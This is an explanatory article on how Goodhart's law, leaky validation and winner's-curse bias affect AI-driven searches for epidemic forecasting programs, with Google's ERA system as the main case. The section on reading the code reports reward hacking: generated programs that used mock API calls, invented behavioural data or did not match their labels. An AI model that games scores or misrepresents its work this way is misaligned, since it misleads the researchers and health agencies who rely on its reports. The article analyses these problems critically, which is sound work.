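# Goodhart's law in automated searches for disease forecasting models

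## What is being minimised, and what is Goodhart's law?

Epidemic forecasters estimate how much disease a population will have in the coming weeks. For influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) in the United States, they mostly try to predict how many people with a confirmed infection hospitals will admit each week. Many epidemiologists and statisticians still write forecasting programs by hand, but AI systems now write them too. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which a language model writes a long series of candidate programs and a search keeps developing those with the lowest error on past data.

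Choosing a model by its past error is an old and reasonable practice. Past error is a measurable proxy for what people care about, which is how well the model will serve those who rely on it next winter. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people use it as the target. An automated search optimises the proxy much harder than a person who compares five models and picks one.

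### What a forecast hub collects

A forecast hub collects weekly forecasts from many teams in one format, scores them and combines them. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run one for influenza, called FluSight, since 2013, and has supported another for COVID-19 since the spring of 2020. Under the 2025-26 guidelines in CDC's *FluSight forecast hub*, teams submit forecasts by 11 p.m. Eastern time every Wednesday from mid-October to 20 May. They predict confirmed influenza hospital admissions for the country, the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico, with one prediction for the current week, whose count does not exist yet, and one for each of the next three weeks. Forecasters call these distances into the future horizons. CDC later compares the predictions with the counts that hospitals report to the National Healthcare Safety Network, a federal system.

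A single number per week would not show how sure the forecaster is, so the hubs ask for quantiles. The forecaster gives admissions a 90% chance of being at or below the 0.9 quantile. The COVID-19 hub asks for 23 quantiles, from 0.01 to 0.99, for every state and horizon. The middle one is the median, and the other 22 form 11 prediction intervals. For example, the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles are the ends of the 80% interval. A complete weekly submission for 52 states and territories at four horizons contains 4,784 numbers.

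The hub then combines the teams' forecasts into a single forecast, called an ensemble. CDC currently does this by taking their median. The ensemble often does better on average than any single model, so a new model usually has to be compared with it. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) reports an influenza ensemble from 2 December 2026 that combined 53 forecasts from 43 groups. It predicted between 14,200 and 53,300 national hospital admissions in the week ending 19 December. The upper figure is nearly four times the lower, and CDC also cautions that ensembles may not reliably predict rapid changes in trend.

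Health agencies want these forecasts for practical reasons, not for a low error score in itself. According to CDC's *Behind the Model*, an explainer on the COVID-19 hub, forecasts of admissions have helped hospitals decide when to buy supplies or postpone elective operations and how many extra staff to arrange. During the pandemic, officials also used forecasts of cases to time public restrictions.

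### How the error score works

The hubs' standard measure is the weighted interval score, or WIS. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out the version in use. It starts from the score for a single interval. Let *l* and *u* be the lower and upper ends of a prediction interval, *y* the number of admissions that occurred, and α the probability that the forecaster leaves outside the interval, so that α is 0.2 for an 80% interval. The interval score is

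$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u).$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition in its brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The score is the width of the interval plus, if the outcome falls outside it, a penalty proportional to how far outside it falls. Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, the penalty is 10 points for each admission by which the outcome falls outside. For a 98% interval, which should very rarely miss the outcome, it is 100 points.

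The WIS combines the scores of *K* such intervals with the error of the median *m*:

$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

On the hubs, *K* is 11. The result is in units of admissions. If a forecaster gives only a median, the result is the distance between that median and the true number.

Suppose two forecasters each give a median of 100 and one 80% interval. Forecaster A is cautious and gives an interval from 80 to 130, while Forecaster B is confident and gives one from 95 to 105.

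| Forecast | 80% interval | WIS if 102 admissions occur | WIS if 150 admissions occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 to 130 | 4.0 | 33.3 |
| B | 95 to 105 | 1.33 | 47.3 |

If 102 people are admitted, both medians are off by 2, which contributes 1 point. A's interval is 50 wide and contributes 0.1 × 50 = 5, so its total is 6 and its score is 6 / 1.5 = 4.0. B's interval is 10 wide and contributes 1, so its total is 2 and its score is 1.33. If 150 people are admitted, both medians are off by 50, which contributes 25 points. The outcome is 20 above A's interval, so A's interval score is 50 + 10 × 20 = 250. It is 45 above B's interval, so B's interval score is 10 + 10 × 45 = 460. Multiplying these interval scores by 0.1 and adding 25 gives totals of 50 for A and 71 for B, which divided by 1.5 give scores of 33.3 and 47.3.

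B scores better than A for any outcome between 91 and 109, but never by more than 2.67 points. When admissions reach 130 or more, A scores better by 14 points. If admissions could only be 102 or 150, B would be the better forecast as long as the chance of 150 was below 16%. A single week's admissions cannot show whether that chance is above or below 16%.

Evaluators rank models by their average WIS over states, horizons and weeks. The WIS is in units of admissions, so large states and large waves affect the average most, unless evaluators score the logarithms of the counts instead.

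### What makes a scoring rule proper

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters do best, in expectation, by reporting what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, gave the standard definition. Write *S*(*P*, *Q*) for the score a forecaster can expect when she reports the distribution *P* and believes *Q*. For a score where lower is better, the rule is proper if

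$$S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q) \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q,$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when *P* and *Q* are the same. (Gneiting and Raftery had the inequality the other way round, since they counted higher scores as better; most recent work counts lower as better, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).) The WIS is proper. It is not strictly proper for whole distributions, because it depends on nothing but the quantiles.

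The penalty of 2/α encourages B to report an honest interval. Suppose she considers raising the top of her 80% interval by one admission. The extra width adds 1 point to her score, but the change subtracts 10 points if admissions exceed the interval. Raising the top therefore lowers her expected score as long as she thinks there is more than a 10% chance of that. Her expected score is lowest where the chance is exactly 10%, which is the upper end of an honest 80% interval. With a smaller penalty, she could improve her expected score by reporting a narrower interval than she believes.

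FluSight used an improper score until its 2018-19 edition. Forecasters assigned probabilities to ordered categories and received credit for all the probability they placed within a few categories of the right one. Bracher and colleagues recount that the aim was to measure accuracy at a level that mattered in practice. But with three categories and a tolerance of one category either way, a forecaster who thinks all three equally likely does better by misreporting her belief. She loses credit whenever an outer category occurs if she reports it honestly, but gets full credit every time if she claims to be certain of the middle one.

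Two proper scores can still rank the same forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compared a wide forecast with a mean of 60 admissions against a narrower one with a mean of 80, when 190 admissions occurred. The wide forecast does better on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the exact outcome. The narrower forecast does better on the WIS, with 87.8 against 103.9 (lower is better), because its quantiles were closer to 190. The WIS ranking seems right to Bracher and colleagues for planning hospital beds, since the forecast centred on 80 would have prompted somewhat more preparation. They grant that the choice of score ought to depend on the consequences of different mistakes, and that the logarithmic score may be safer where a single badly wrong forecast would do serious harm.

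Propriety concerns a forecaster who does not yet know the outcome, which limits the protection it gives an automated search. On past weeks, a program that stored the true admissions could set every quantile to the right number and get a perfect score of zero, even though the WIS is a proper scoring rule. The choice of weeks used for scoring protects against this.

### Which weeks the score comes from

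Training data are the past weeks from which a program estimates its own parameters, such as how strongly this week's admissions depend on last week's. The validation window is the set of past weeks on which a search compares candidate programs and chooses one. In the COVID-19 study by Aygün and colleagues, the window covered the six weeks before each forecasting period, and the training data ran from 8 August 2020 up to the window. The window and the end of the training data moved forward as the 2024-25 season went on.

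A holdout is past data kept out of the search and used only to measure the selected model. In the Google study, the weeks after each six-week window were the holdout. If a team sees a disappointing result on the holdout, changes the model and tries again, the holdout becomes a second validation window, because the team is now using it to choose a model.

All of this is retrospective evaluation, in which the outcomes were already on record when somebody built the model. In epidemiology, hospitals report late and correct their figures, so splitting the data by date can still let in information from the future. A fair test therefore needs the data vintage that forecasters had on the day, meaning the data as they stood on that date. Aygün and colleagues used the data available on 1 May 2025, near the end of the season, so their models could draw on corrections that the hub's teams did not have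 when they made their forecasts. In the data that Bracher and Funk (2026) re-analysed in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, the latest count available on forecast day later changed by more than 10% in about 40% of cases.

Prospective evaluation scores forecasts that a team submitted before the outcomes existed. Forecast hubs are designed for this. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the hub records when each submission became public, so that anyone can check that the forecast came first. These forecasts can't use stored answers or later corrections to the data. However, a team that wants a season's worth of evidence has to wait a season to get it.

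### Where the law comes from

The economist Charles Goodhart, a former chief adviser to the Bank of England, coined the law at a conference in Sydney in 1975. According to his own account in *Goodhart's law* (2018), central banks began setting targets for the money supply in the early 1970s to control inflation. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had until then kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". He meant this half as a joke and based it on limited observation.

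The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known wording of the law in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". McIntyre (2000) points out that she was following an earlier discussion by the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin.

Goodhart's explanation was largely about behaviour. When an authority tries to control a quantity, the people it governs adjust, and the authority may too. A virus does not respond to a leaderboard, but the law is still relevant to forecasting models because of how they are selected. The central banks had picked their measures by track record. Some of the stability they saw was probably due to chance, and that part would not have lasted even if no bank or borrower had changed its behaviour. An automated search also picks programs by track record, from far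 more candidates.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimisation. They distinguish four variants, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest kind. The proxy equals the goal plus some noise, *M* = *G* + noise, so selecting for a good value of the proxy also selects for favourable noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable wherever the proxy is inexact. For the two forecasters in the table, suppose that 150 admissions occur in one week out of five and 102 in the rest. Over the long run A is the better forecaster, with an average score of 9.9 against B's 10.5. But if the weeks are independent, a six-week validation window has a 26% chance of containing no 150-admission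 week, and B then scores much better. A forum reply, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that this does not feel like what the original law was about, and that including it makes the definition very broad. That is a fair objection to the use of the term, but Goodhart's own example probably involved this effect too, since the central banks chose their targets by past fit.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. This can happen because people learned the relationship from too narrow a range of cases, or because a different process takes over beyond some point. Suppose the validation window falls in a quiet autumn. Narrow intervals score well in quiet weeks, so the search favours programs with narrower and narrower intervals, and may end with one that cannot widen them when admissions start to double.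 Winter would hurt most models, so the Goodhart effect is only the extra harm from selecting so strongly for performance in quiet weeks. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, liken the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and regard extremal failures as harder to anticipate because the change in behaviour is sudden.

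Causal Goodhart comes from acting on the system. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a planner who uses a model of wind speed to site windmills and forgets that a great many windmills will slow the wind. In forecasting, a health department might see a prediction of a steep rise, promote vaccination and advise people to stay at home when ill, preventing part of the rise. The forecast would then have a poor WIS even though it was useful. This problem arises once people use the forecasts. A search over past weeks cannot cause it by itself, because its choices cannot affect admissions that have already happened.

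The adversarial variant requires another party with its own aims. A team that cares only about finishing first, and is in second place with two weeks of the season left, has a reason to submit a bolder forecast than it believes. An honest forecast much like the leader's will leave it second, while a bolder one might win. The WIS is still a proper score, but the prize for first place rewards the dishonest forecast.

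### Overfitting and the wrong measure

A model overfits when it reproduces chance patterns in its past data that will not recur. Overfitting is one route to a Goodhart failure, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, count it as an instance of the law. The WIS may be the right score to minimise, but a model's WIS on a few past weeks is a poor guide to its WIS on future ones. More weeks of data reduce the problem, and a clean holdout or a season of prospective scores will usually expose it.

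A search can also fail because its measure leaves out something the agency needs, and scoring fresh data in the same way will not expose the problem. Bracher and colleagues note that forecasts that treat each week separately often do not reflect the peak demand on hospitals over a period. For example, two models might both give a hospital a 10% chance of reaching 150 admissions, more than it can handle, in each of the next four weeks. In one model the bad weeks come together, so the chance of at least one in the month is 10%. In the other they are independent, and the chance is 34%. The hospital would want to know which chance it faces, but if the two models agree on all 23 quantiles for each week, their WIS will be identical in every season.

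## How does an automated search build a forecasting model?

Google calls its system Empirical Research Assistance, or ERA. Aygün and colleagues first described it in September 2025, and *Nature* published the final paper in 2026. ERA can work on any problem where a computer can score a program's output, and the team tried it on problems including gene-expression data, satellite images and difficult integrals. For COVID-19, the programs were forecasting models and the score was the WIS.

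### From prompt to score

ERA uses a method called tree search. At each step, it sends a prompt to a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash in this study). The prompt describes the task, the data and the error score, and includes an existing program and its score. The language model replies with a new version of the program in Python. ERA runs this version in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage, and calculates its score. It then adds the new program to the tree as a branch of the old one.

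Aygün and colleagues print one of the COVID-19 prompts in their supplement. In it, they ask the language model for a single function that receives past weeks with their admissions and the weeks to forecast without theirs, so a program can't copy the answers from its inputs. A placeholder shows the required format with a very crude forecast, predicting the average of all past values for every place and week. They also ask for code that "will generalize well", but the search can only reward a low score on the validation window. The language model may list several settings for its program, and the scoring code tries each one, so one program can amount to several candidates.

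Testing a candidate takes little computing time. A COVID-19 program took about 1.2 minutes to run on an ordinary processor. One search generated 2,000 programs, which would take 40 hours to run one after another, and used about 26 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

### Choosing which program to rewrite

A search that always rewrote the best program so far could get stuck, because a program with a slightly worse score may have more room to improve. ERA therefore gives a bonus to programs that it has seldom developed. At each step it picks the program *u* with the highest value of

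$$\text{RankScore}(u) + c\cdot\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+V(u)}.$$

The first term depends on the program's rank by score. The second is the bonus, usually called the exploration term. *n* is the number of programs in the tree, *V*(*u*) is one plus the number of programs descended from *u*, *N* is the sum of *V* over the whole tree, and *c* is a constant the team set to 1.

Suppose the tree has four programs, and the rank score runs in equal steps from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. ERA started with A, rewrote it twice to get B and D, and then rewrote B to get C. B has the lowest WIS, followed by C, D and A. The table shows what happens if every further rewrite of B is worse than C.

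| Failed rewrites of B | Total for B | Total for C | ERA rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.24 | 1.02 | B |
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.08 | B |
| 2 | 1.12 | 1.11 | B |
| 3 | 1.10 | 1.13 | C |

B stays first in the ranking, but its bonus shrinks with each new descendant. After three failures, ERA picks C instead. ERA never discards a program, so it can return to B later, or even to A.

The bonus matters less as the tree grows. In a tree of 1,000 programs that are on average 20 rewrites away from the first, a program that ERA has never rewritten gets a bonus of about 0.07. This lets it overtake programs up to about 70 places higher, so most of the rewriting happens near the top of the ranking.

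Aygün and colleagues use ranks instead of raw scores so that the same constant works for very different tasks. As a result, a program ranks one place above the next program whether its WIS is lower by 0.01 or by 10, so a difference too small to mean anything counts as much as a large one.

When the search ends, ERA returns the program with the best score in the whole tree, without a second test. The team added one for the gene-expression task, where they repeated each search three times and used a fresh sample of cells to choose among the three winners. For COVID-19, they chose among repeated searches using the same six weeks that had guided the searches. A winner picked this way will tend to have a score that overstates its accuracy, as the next section explains.

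### Does the tree help?

Another method is best-of-N sampling, which means asking a language model for many separate programs and keeping the best, without using a tree. A referee for *Nature* asked whether ERA did better than this, and the final paper compares the two on an influenza forecasting task. The table gives the WIS.

| Language model | Best of 1,000 separate programs | ERA with 128 programs |
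|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 106.55 | 93.07 |
| Mistral Medium | 95.73 | 87.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.03 | 84.56 |
| GPT-5 | 78.04 | 74.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.39 | 72.70 |

ERA had the lower WIS with all five language models, and its WIS was 21% lower with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each figure is the best of three attempts. Repeated attempts typically differed by about 1 point, so the gap for Claude Sonnet 4.6 could easily be due to chance.

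However, all of these scores come from the validation set, which both methods used to choose their winners. The comparison therefore shows that tree search is better at finding programs with a low score on the weeks in that set. The table doesn't show whether tree search's programs also forecast other weeks better.

### A season of forecasts in hindsight

The main COVID-19 study was a retrospective evaluation of the 2024-25 season, in 14 rounds that started two weeks apart. In the first round, ERA compared programs on forecasts dated from 5 October to 9 November 2024. Each program made 1,248 forecasts, one for each combination of six weekly dates, four horizons and 52 states and territories. The team then scored the winner's forecasts dated 16, 23 and 30 November. The programs used only past admissions and the population of each place. The team entered zeros for missing counts so that the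 programs would run.

Over the season, the winners had an average WIS of 26, about 10% better than the 29 of the hub's ensemble. They also had the lower WIS in most states. These results combine 14 programs, one from each round. For the real-time test in 2025-26, Google switched to one program per disease. In their replies to the referees, Aygün and colleagues say they generally ran each experiment three times. If they did so here, the 14 winners came from about 84,000 programs.

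The holdout and the validation window had different forecast dates but appear to have shared some of the weeks being predicted. A forecast dated 9 November also predicts admissions for the next three weeks, up to 30 November. Aygün and colleagues list all four horizons for every round, so the choice of winning program appears to have depended partly on admissions from the second half of November. If so, half of the 12 combinations of date and horizon in each holdout fell in weeks that had already influenced the choice. A forecaster working live on 16 November would not have had the admission counts for those weeks. The advantage was probably small, as long as the programs did not also receive the counts as inputs.

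The age of the data is a more serious problem. Aygün and colleagues acknowledge that by using the figures of 1 May 2025 for the whole season they were "ignoring potential differences in data available at the date of forecast". (The May date can't apply to everything. The last forecasts in the study are dated 31 May, so the team must have scored them against later figures.)

*Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025), a blog post by a modeller who had submitted COVID-19 forecasts to the hub during the pandemic, raised this kind of problem within days of the preprint. The modeller thought the gene-expression results looked real but was "more reserved" about the forecasting. Models that looked strong on past data had failed in real time before, because agencies correct their counts late and some states do not report every week. The modeller still considered beating the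 ensemble across so many places and horizons a notable achievement, and wanted to see a live test.

That seems to be the right reading of the 10%. The study doesn't show how much of the lead would have remained if ERA had used the same uncorrected figures as the hub's teams.

### Fifty strategies and three weeks in April

The best-known claim about ERA is that it produced 14 models that beat the ensemble. That claim comes from a different experiment, in which the team gave ERA ideas to follow.

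ERA first copied eight models from the hub, working from little more than the short description each team had published of its model. For example, one model from the University of Massachusetts takes the fourth root of every count, uses the previous six weeks of data to predict admissions, and applies the same coefficients in every state. Six of ERA's eight copies had a lower WIS than the originals. The originals of the other two had used data that ERA did not have.

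The next step was to create hybrids of the copied models. For each pair, Gemini compared the two best programs and described how they differed. ERA then ran a new search with a prompt that included this description and an instruction to combine the best parts of both programs. Finally, the team took ideas from two other Google systems, Deep Research and AI co-scientist, which can propose new methods after reading the literature.

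The paper reports 26 hybrids in its main text but 28 in its methods section. Eight models can form 28 pairs, and the supplement lists all 28 by name, so ERA almost certainly built 28. That would make the full count 50 strategies.

| Source of the idea | Strategies tried | Beat the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of hub models | 8 | 1 |
| Hybrids | 28 | 10 |
| Deep Research | 10 | 2 |
| AI co-scientist | 4 | 1 |
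| Total | 50 | 14 |

Of the strategies, 28% beat the ensemble. Nine of the others did worse than the hub's baseline, a simple model that serves as a minimum standard. With 2,000 programs per search, ERA compared about 100,000 programs on the same six forecast dates, from 22 February to 29 March 2025. The team also used those dates to choose the two parent programs of each hybrid, so each hybrid benefited from three searches on the same weeks.

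The holdout for all 50 strategies consisted only of forecasts dated 5, 12 and 19 April 2025. The best hybrid combined a model that estimates how fast the infection is spreading with one that relies on averages for the time of year. Its average WIS was 11.63, against 12.85 for the ensemble. The ensemble's score was less than half its average for the season, which suggests that these were quiet weeks. None of the 14 winning strategies was tested on the winter wave.

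Google's own program from the season-long study scored 14.39 in these three weeks of April, 12% worse than the ensemble, although the same procedure beat the ensemble by 10% over the season. When a referee asked about this result, Aygün and colleagues replied that they had chosen the weeks blindly and that the program happened to do relatively badly in them. There is no reason to doubt this, but three weeks are a very short test. The best hybrid's 9.5% lead in April could also have been specific to those weeks.

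The referee also asked whether the validation scores could have been used to predict which strategy would do best. The best hybrid on the holdout had come second in validation, and the team reported that the two sets of scores followed the same general trend. This is good evidence that the validation scores were informative and that the hybrid's success was not pure luck. But a health agency choosing at the end of March would not have known which 14 of the 50 strategies would beat the ensemble. If it had gone by the validation scores, it would not have picked the strategy that came first on the holdout.

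### Could a flat forecast have won?

In some quiet phases of COVID-19, a program can improve its score considerably by predicting a low, constant number with narrow intervals. The referee also asked for plots of ERA's forecasts, to check that it had not scored well just because it happened to be tested in such a phase.

Aygün and colleagues added plots for five places, and others that followed four places through the whole season. They concluded that the better scores came from more accurate forecasts across different conditions, not only in calm periods. The referee found the plots helpful but said the best hybrid's April forecasts looked like straight lines, though very effective ones, and those of Google's season-long program were relatively flat, with a small dip in the middle. The referee thought the clearest advantage of both was that their intervals were narrower than the ensemble's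 and still usually contained the outcome.

The final caption in the supplement presents the narrower intervals as a sign of "higher predictive precision". They might be, but Forecaster B's narrow intervals in the previous section also scored well until admissions jumped, and a quiet April provides little evidence of how intervals would perform during a jump. Intervals that always contain the outcome are not proof of quality either, since a well-calibrated 80% interval should miss about one time in five.

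The season-long study better addresses the referee's concern because it ran through the winter, when a flat and narrow forecast should have done badly, and ERA's programs still had the lower average WIS. The concern is stronger for the 14 strategies, whose scores come entirely from April.

One of ERA's programs illustrates how this could happen. When ERA copied a hub model based on seasonal averages, it added an adjustable factor that pulls every prediction towards zero. Statisticians often shrink predictions this way because it can stop a model from overreacting to noise. But the factor also lowers the error whenever admissions are falling below their usual level for the season, so a search over those weeks would favour it whether or not it reduced overreaction to noise.

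### Reading the code

Another referee raised reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Aygün and colleagues agreed that this was a real risk and that AI systems can "cheat". To guard against it, they kept the test scores away from the search, so that ERA could not optimise them, and had people read the winning programs. They argued that this is feasible because ERA produces ordinary code, and that reading the code takes far less time than inventing the method would have.

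According to the supplement, experts judged that 46 of 51 COVID-19 programs followed the idea in the prompt, four followed it partly and one did not follow it at all. One program was supposed to combine genetic data with measurements of the virus in wastewater, but it used "mock API calls", which only imitated a connection to outside data. Another made up the behavioural data it was meant to use. The experts still counted both as following the idea.

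The program that did not follow its idea at all was labelled STGNN, for "spatio-temporal graph neural network", a type of model that can represent how infections spread between neighbouring states. According to the experts, its code was a much simpler model that predicts admissions from recent admissions. The blog post had singled out a spatio-temporal graph neural network as one of ERA's more unconventional models. A reader who relies on the strategies' names could misunderstand what ERA discovered, even where the scores are correct.

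The experts checked whether each program matched its description. This would catch a program that obviously cheats, but it doesn't test whether a program does well for reasons that will still hold next winter. The factor that pulls predictions towards zero, for example, passed the inspection and earned its program the verdict "Follow + Innovate".

A third referee complained that there was little about when the method fails. The team promised a section on "Limitations and Failure Modes" that would cover reward hacking, but the revised preprint has no section with that name. The closest passage is in the supplement and concerns a simulated zebrafish brain. An unrestricted search produced models that predicted the brain's activity using "statistical shortcuts". When researchers gave ERA a diagram of how the neurons were connected, it found the mechanism that produced the activity. The researchers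 could recognise the shortcuts because they knew how the simulation worked.

In the same passage, Aygün and colleagues describe designing a score as trial and error, in which scientists revise the score when the results do not serve their purpose. In ERA, revising the score is up to the users. The COVID-19 study used the hub's WIS as its score throughout.

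## Why does the winner's past score overstate its accuracy?

An ERA search scores every program on the same six weekly forecast dates. The program with the lowest score probably forecasts well, but it was probably also lucky with those dates, so its score overstates its accuracy. This selection bias would arise even if a careful statistician wrote all 2,000 programs in advance and scored each one once on perfect data.

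### The lowest of many noisy scores

Let $T_i$ be the true WIS of program *i*, meaning its average over a very large number of weeks like those in the validation window. Its observed score is

$$X_i = T_i + e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is the noise from the particular weeks in the window. The noise averages zero, so if someone names a program in advance, its score is right on average.

The lowest score is not. It can never be higher than the score of any particular program, so its expected value can't be higher than any program's true WIS, including that of the best one. If *w* is the winner,

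$$E\left[\min_i X_i\right] \le \min_i T_i \le E[T_w].$$

The second inequality holds because the winner can't truly be better than the best candidate. The winning score is therefore too low, on average, as an estimate of either the winner's accuracy or the best accuracy available. The two sides of the first inequality are equal only if the same program would win whatever the noise.

An invented example gives an idea of the size. Suppose every program has a true WIS of 29, so there is nothing to choose between them, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. If the noise of any two programs has correlation ρ, the expected lowest score among *N* programs is

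$$29 - 2\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_N,$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of *N* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 2.51 for 100 draws and 3.44 for 2,000.

| Number of programs | Expected lowest score, independent noise | Expected lowest score, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| 10 | 25.9 | 28.0 |
| 100 | 24.0 | 27.4 |
| 2,000 | 22.1 | 26.8 |

A team that picks the best-scoring of 2,000 independent programs would think the winner was 24% better than a rival model with a weighted interval score (WIS) of 29, even though the two are equally good. Most of this overstatement arises early in the search, since going from 100 programs to 2,000 lowers the winning score by less than going from one to ten.

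Correlation reduces the bias because shared luck doesn't help one program beat another. An easy month lowers every program's score, and programs that share an ancestor make many of the same mistakes. At a correlation of 0.9, only a tenth of the noise variance is specific to each program, and the bias falls from 6.9 points to 2.2. ERA's programs are rewrites of one another, so the right-hand column probably describes them better.

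*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the same formula for model selection and relates it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize's value. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made a profit.

This bias affects the score on the validation window. It does not explain ERA's season-long average of 26, which came from later forecast dates, except to the extent that the validation windows and holdouts shared some weeks.

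### How much of the lead is real?

Real programs do differ in accuracy. Suppose their true WIS varies around 29 with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 2. The observed scores then have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, and true differences account for one fifth of it. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate of a program's true WIS is

$$E[T_i \mid X_i] = 29 + \frac{1^2}{1^2+2^2}\,(X_i-29).$$

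Only a fifth of a program's apparent advantage over the average is likely to be real. The best of 2,000 programs would be expected to score 21.3, which is 7.7 points better than average, but its expected true WIS is 27.5, which is only 1.5 points better. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it pulls each score towards the average. If the assumed spread of true accuracy is right, the winner needs no further correction for having been picked as the best.

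If the noise in the programs' scores has a correlation of 0.9, each program's own noise has a variance of 0.4 instead of 4, and 71% of the winner's lead over the average program is real. But programs related closely enough to share this much noise probably also differ less in true accuracy. If their true WIS has a standard deviation of only 0.2, the real share drops to 9%.

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the general problem its name in decision analysis. It showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even when each estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler's remedy was a Bayesian adjustment like the one above, which they described as "disciplined skepticism". Their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revised some of the figures but kept the finding that disappointment shrinks as the true values differ more.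 For example, with a noise of 2 and two equally good programs, the winner's score is too low by 1.1 points on average. If one program is truly better by 4 points, it usually wins, and the average error falls to 0.4.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested such an adjustment, called shrinkage, on language models that rewrite their own instructions. The models wrote four new versions of the instructions at a time for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school maths problems, and Hu and Tang scored each version on 600 held-out questions. They then picked winners using small subsets of these questions and measured them on the rest. When they used 16 questions for picking, the winner's real advantage over its group's average was between 1% and 51% of its advantage on those 16, depending on the model and task. Shrinkage reduced the average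 error in estimates of the winners' advantages from 5.0 percentage points to 0.6.

Shrinkage requires an estimate of how noisy the scores are, and Hu and Tang found that estimates from a single run were imprecise. The normal formula also gave too much weight to the scores when a few of the rewrites were very bad. Both problems could affect a forecasting search, where some programs fail badly and the window is short.

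If some programs have noisier scores than others, shrinkage can also change which one should win. Suppose one program scores 24 with a noise standard deviation of 2, and another scores 25 with a noise standard deviation of 1. If we still assume that true WIS varies around 29 with a standard deviation of 1, the first estimate becomes 28 and the second becomes 27. The second program is therefore the better choice, although a search that compares raw scores would pick the first. Forecaster B's average score would be noisy in this way, because its narrow intervals scored very well in ordinary weeks and very badly after a jump.

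### How much evidence is in six weeks?

A program's validation score averages 1,248 scores from 52 states and territories. Averaging cancels out less luck than it would if those scores were independent. Successive forecasts overlap, so the 1,248 forecasts cover only nine distinct weeks, or 468 admission counts. Those counts are not independent either, because one national wave drives most of them. A program that responds slowly to growth will score worse than a faster one in Ohio, Georgia and Texas in the same weeks.

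A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* scores all have the same variance and any two of them have correlation *r*, their average is as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent scores. With 1,248 scores and a correlation of 0.01, the effective sample size is 93. With a correlation of 0.1, it is 10, and it could never exceed 10 however many counties or hospitals the evaluators added. Real correlations are uneven, and higher between neighbouring states and adjacent horizons, so this is only a rough guide. When choosing between two programs, the correlation that matters is the one between differences in their scores. Those differences can also move together across the country, as with the slow and fast programs.

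An analyst who ignores the correlation will shrink the winner's score too little. If the effective sample size is 10, treating all 1,248 scores as independent will make her underestimate the noise by a factor of about 11. In the example with independent programs, she would estimate the noise's standard deviation as 0.18 instead of 2, and conclude that 97% of the winner's advantage was real instead of 20%.

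With the WIS, the average rests on even less evidence, because a few large errors can dominate it. Bracher and Funk found that the forecasts from a single date, 28 December 2024, accounted for 28% of ERA's reported lead over the hub's ensemble. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for 20%. They attribute the lead to corrected hospital counts that ERA had and the ensemble didn't, so it isn't an example of luck, but luck in a few forecasts could change the average just as much.

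More independent evidence reduces the overstatement. In a preregistered study by Hu and Tang, the final score on the selection questions exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The models reused the same questions over many rounds, so these gaps include more than the bias from a single choice. For epidemic forecasts, the equivalent of adding questions is adding seasons, although older seasons may be less like the next one. Adding more states from the same season provides much less independent evidence.

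### Was it the wrong choice?

A search can pick the best program even if that program's score is inflated. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) consider companies that test several versions of a product and adopt the one that did best. They distinguish the difference between the winner's score and its true value from regret, which is how much the company loses by not adopting the truly best version.

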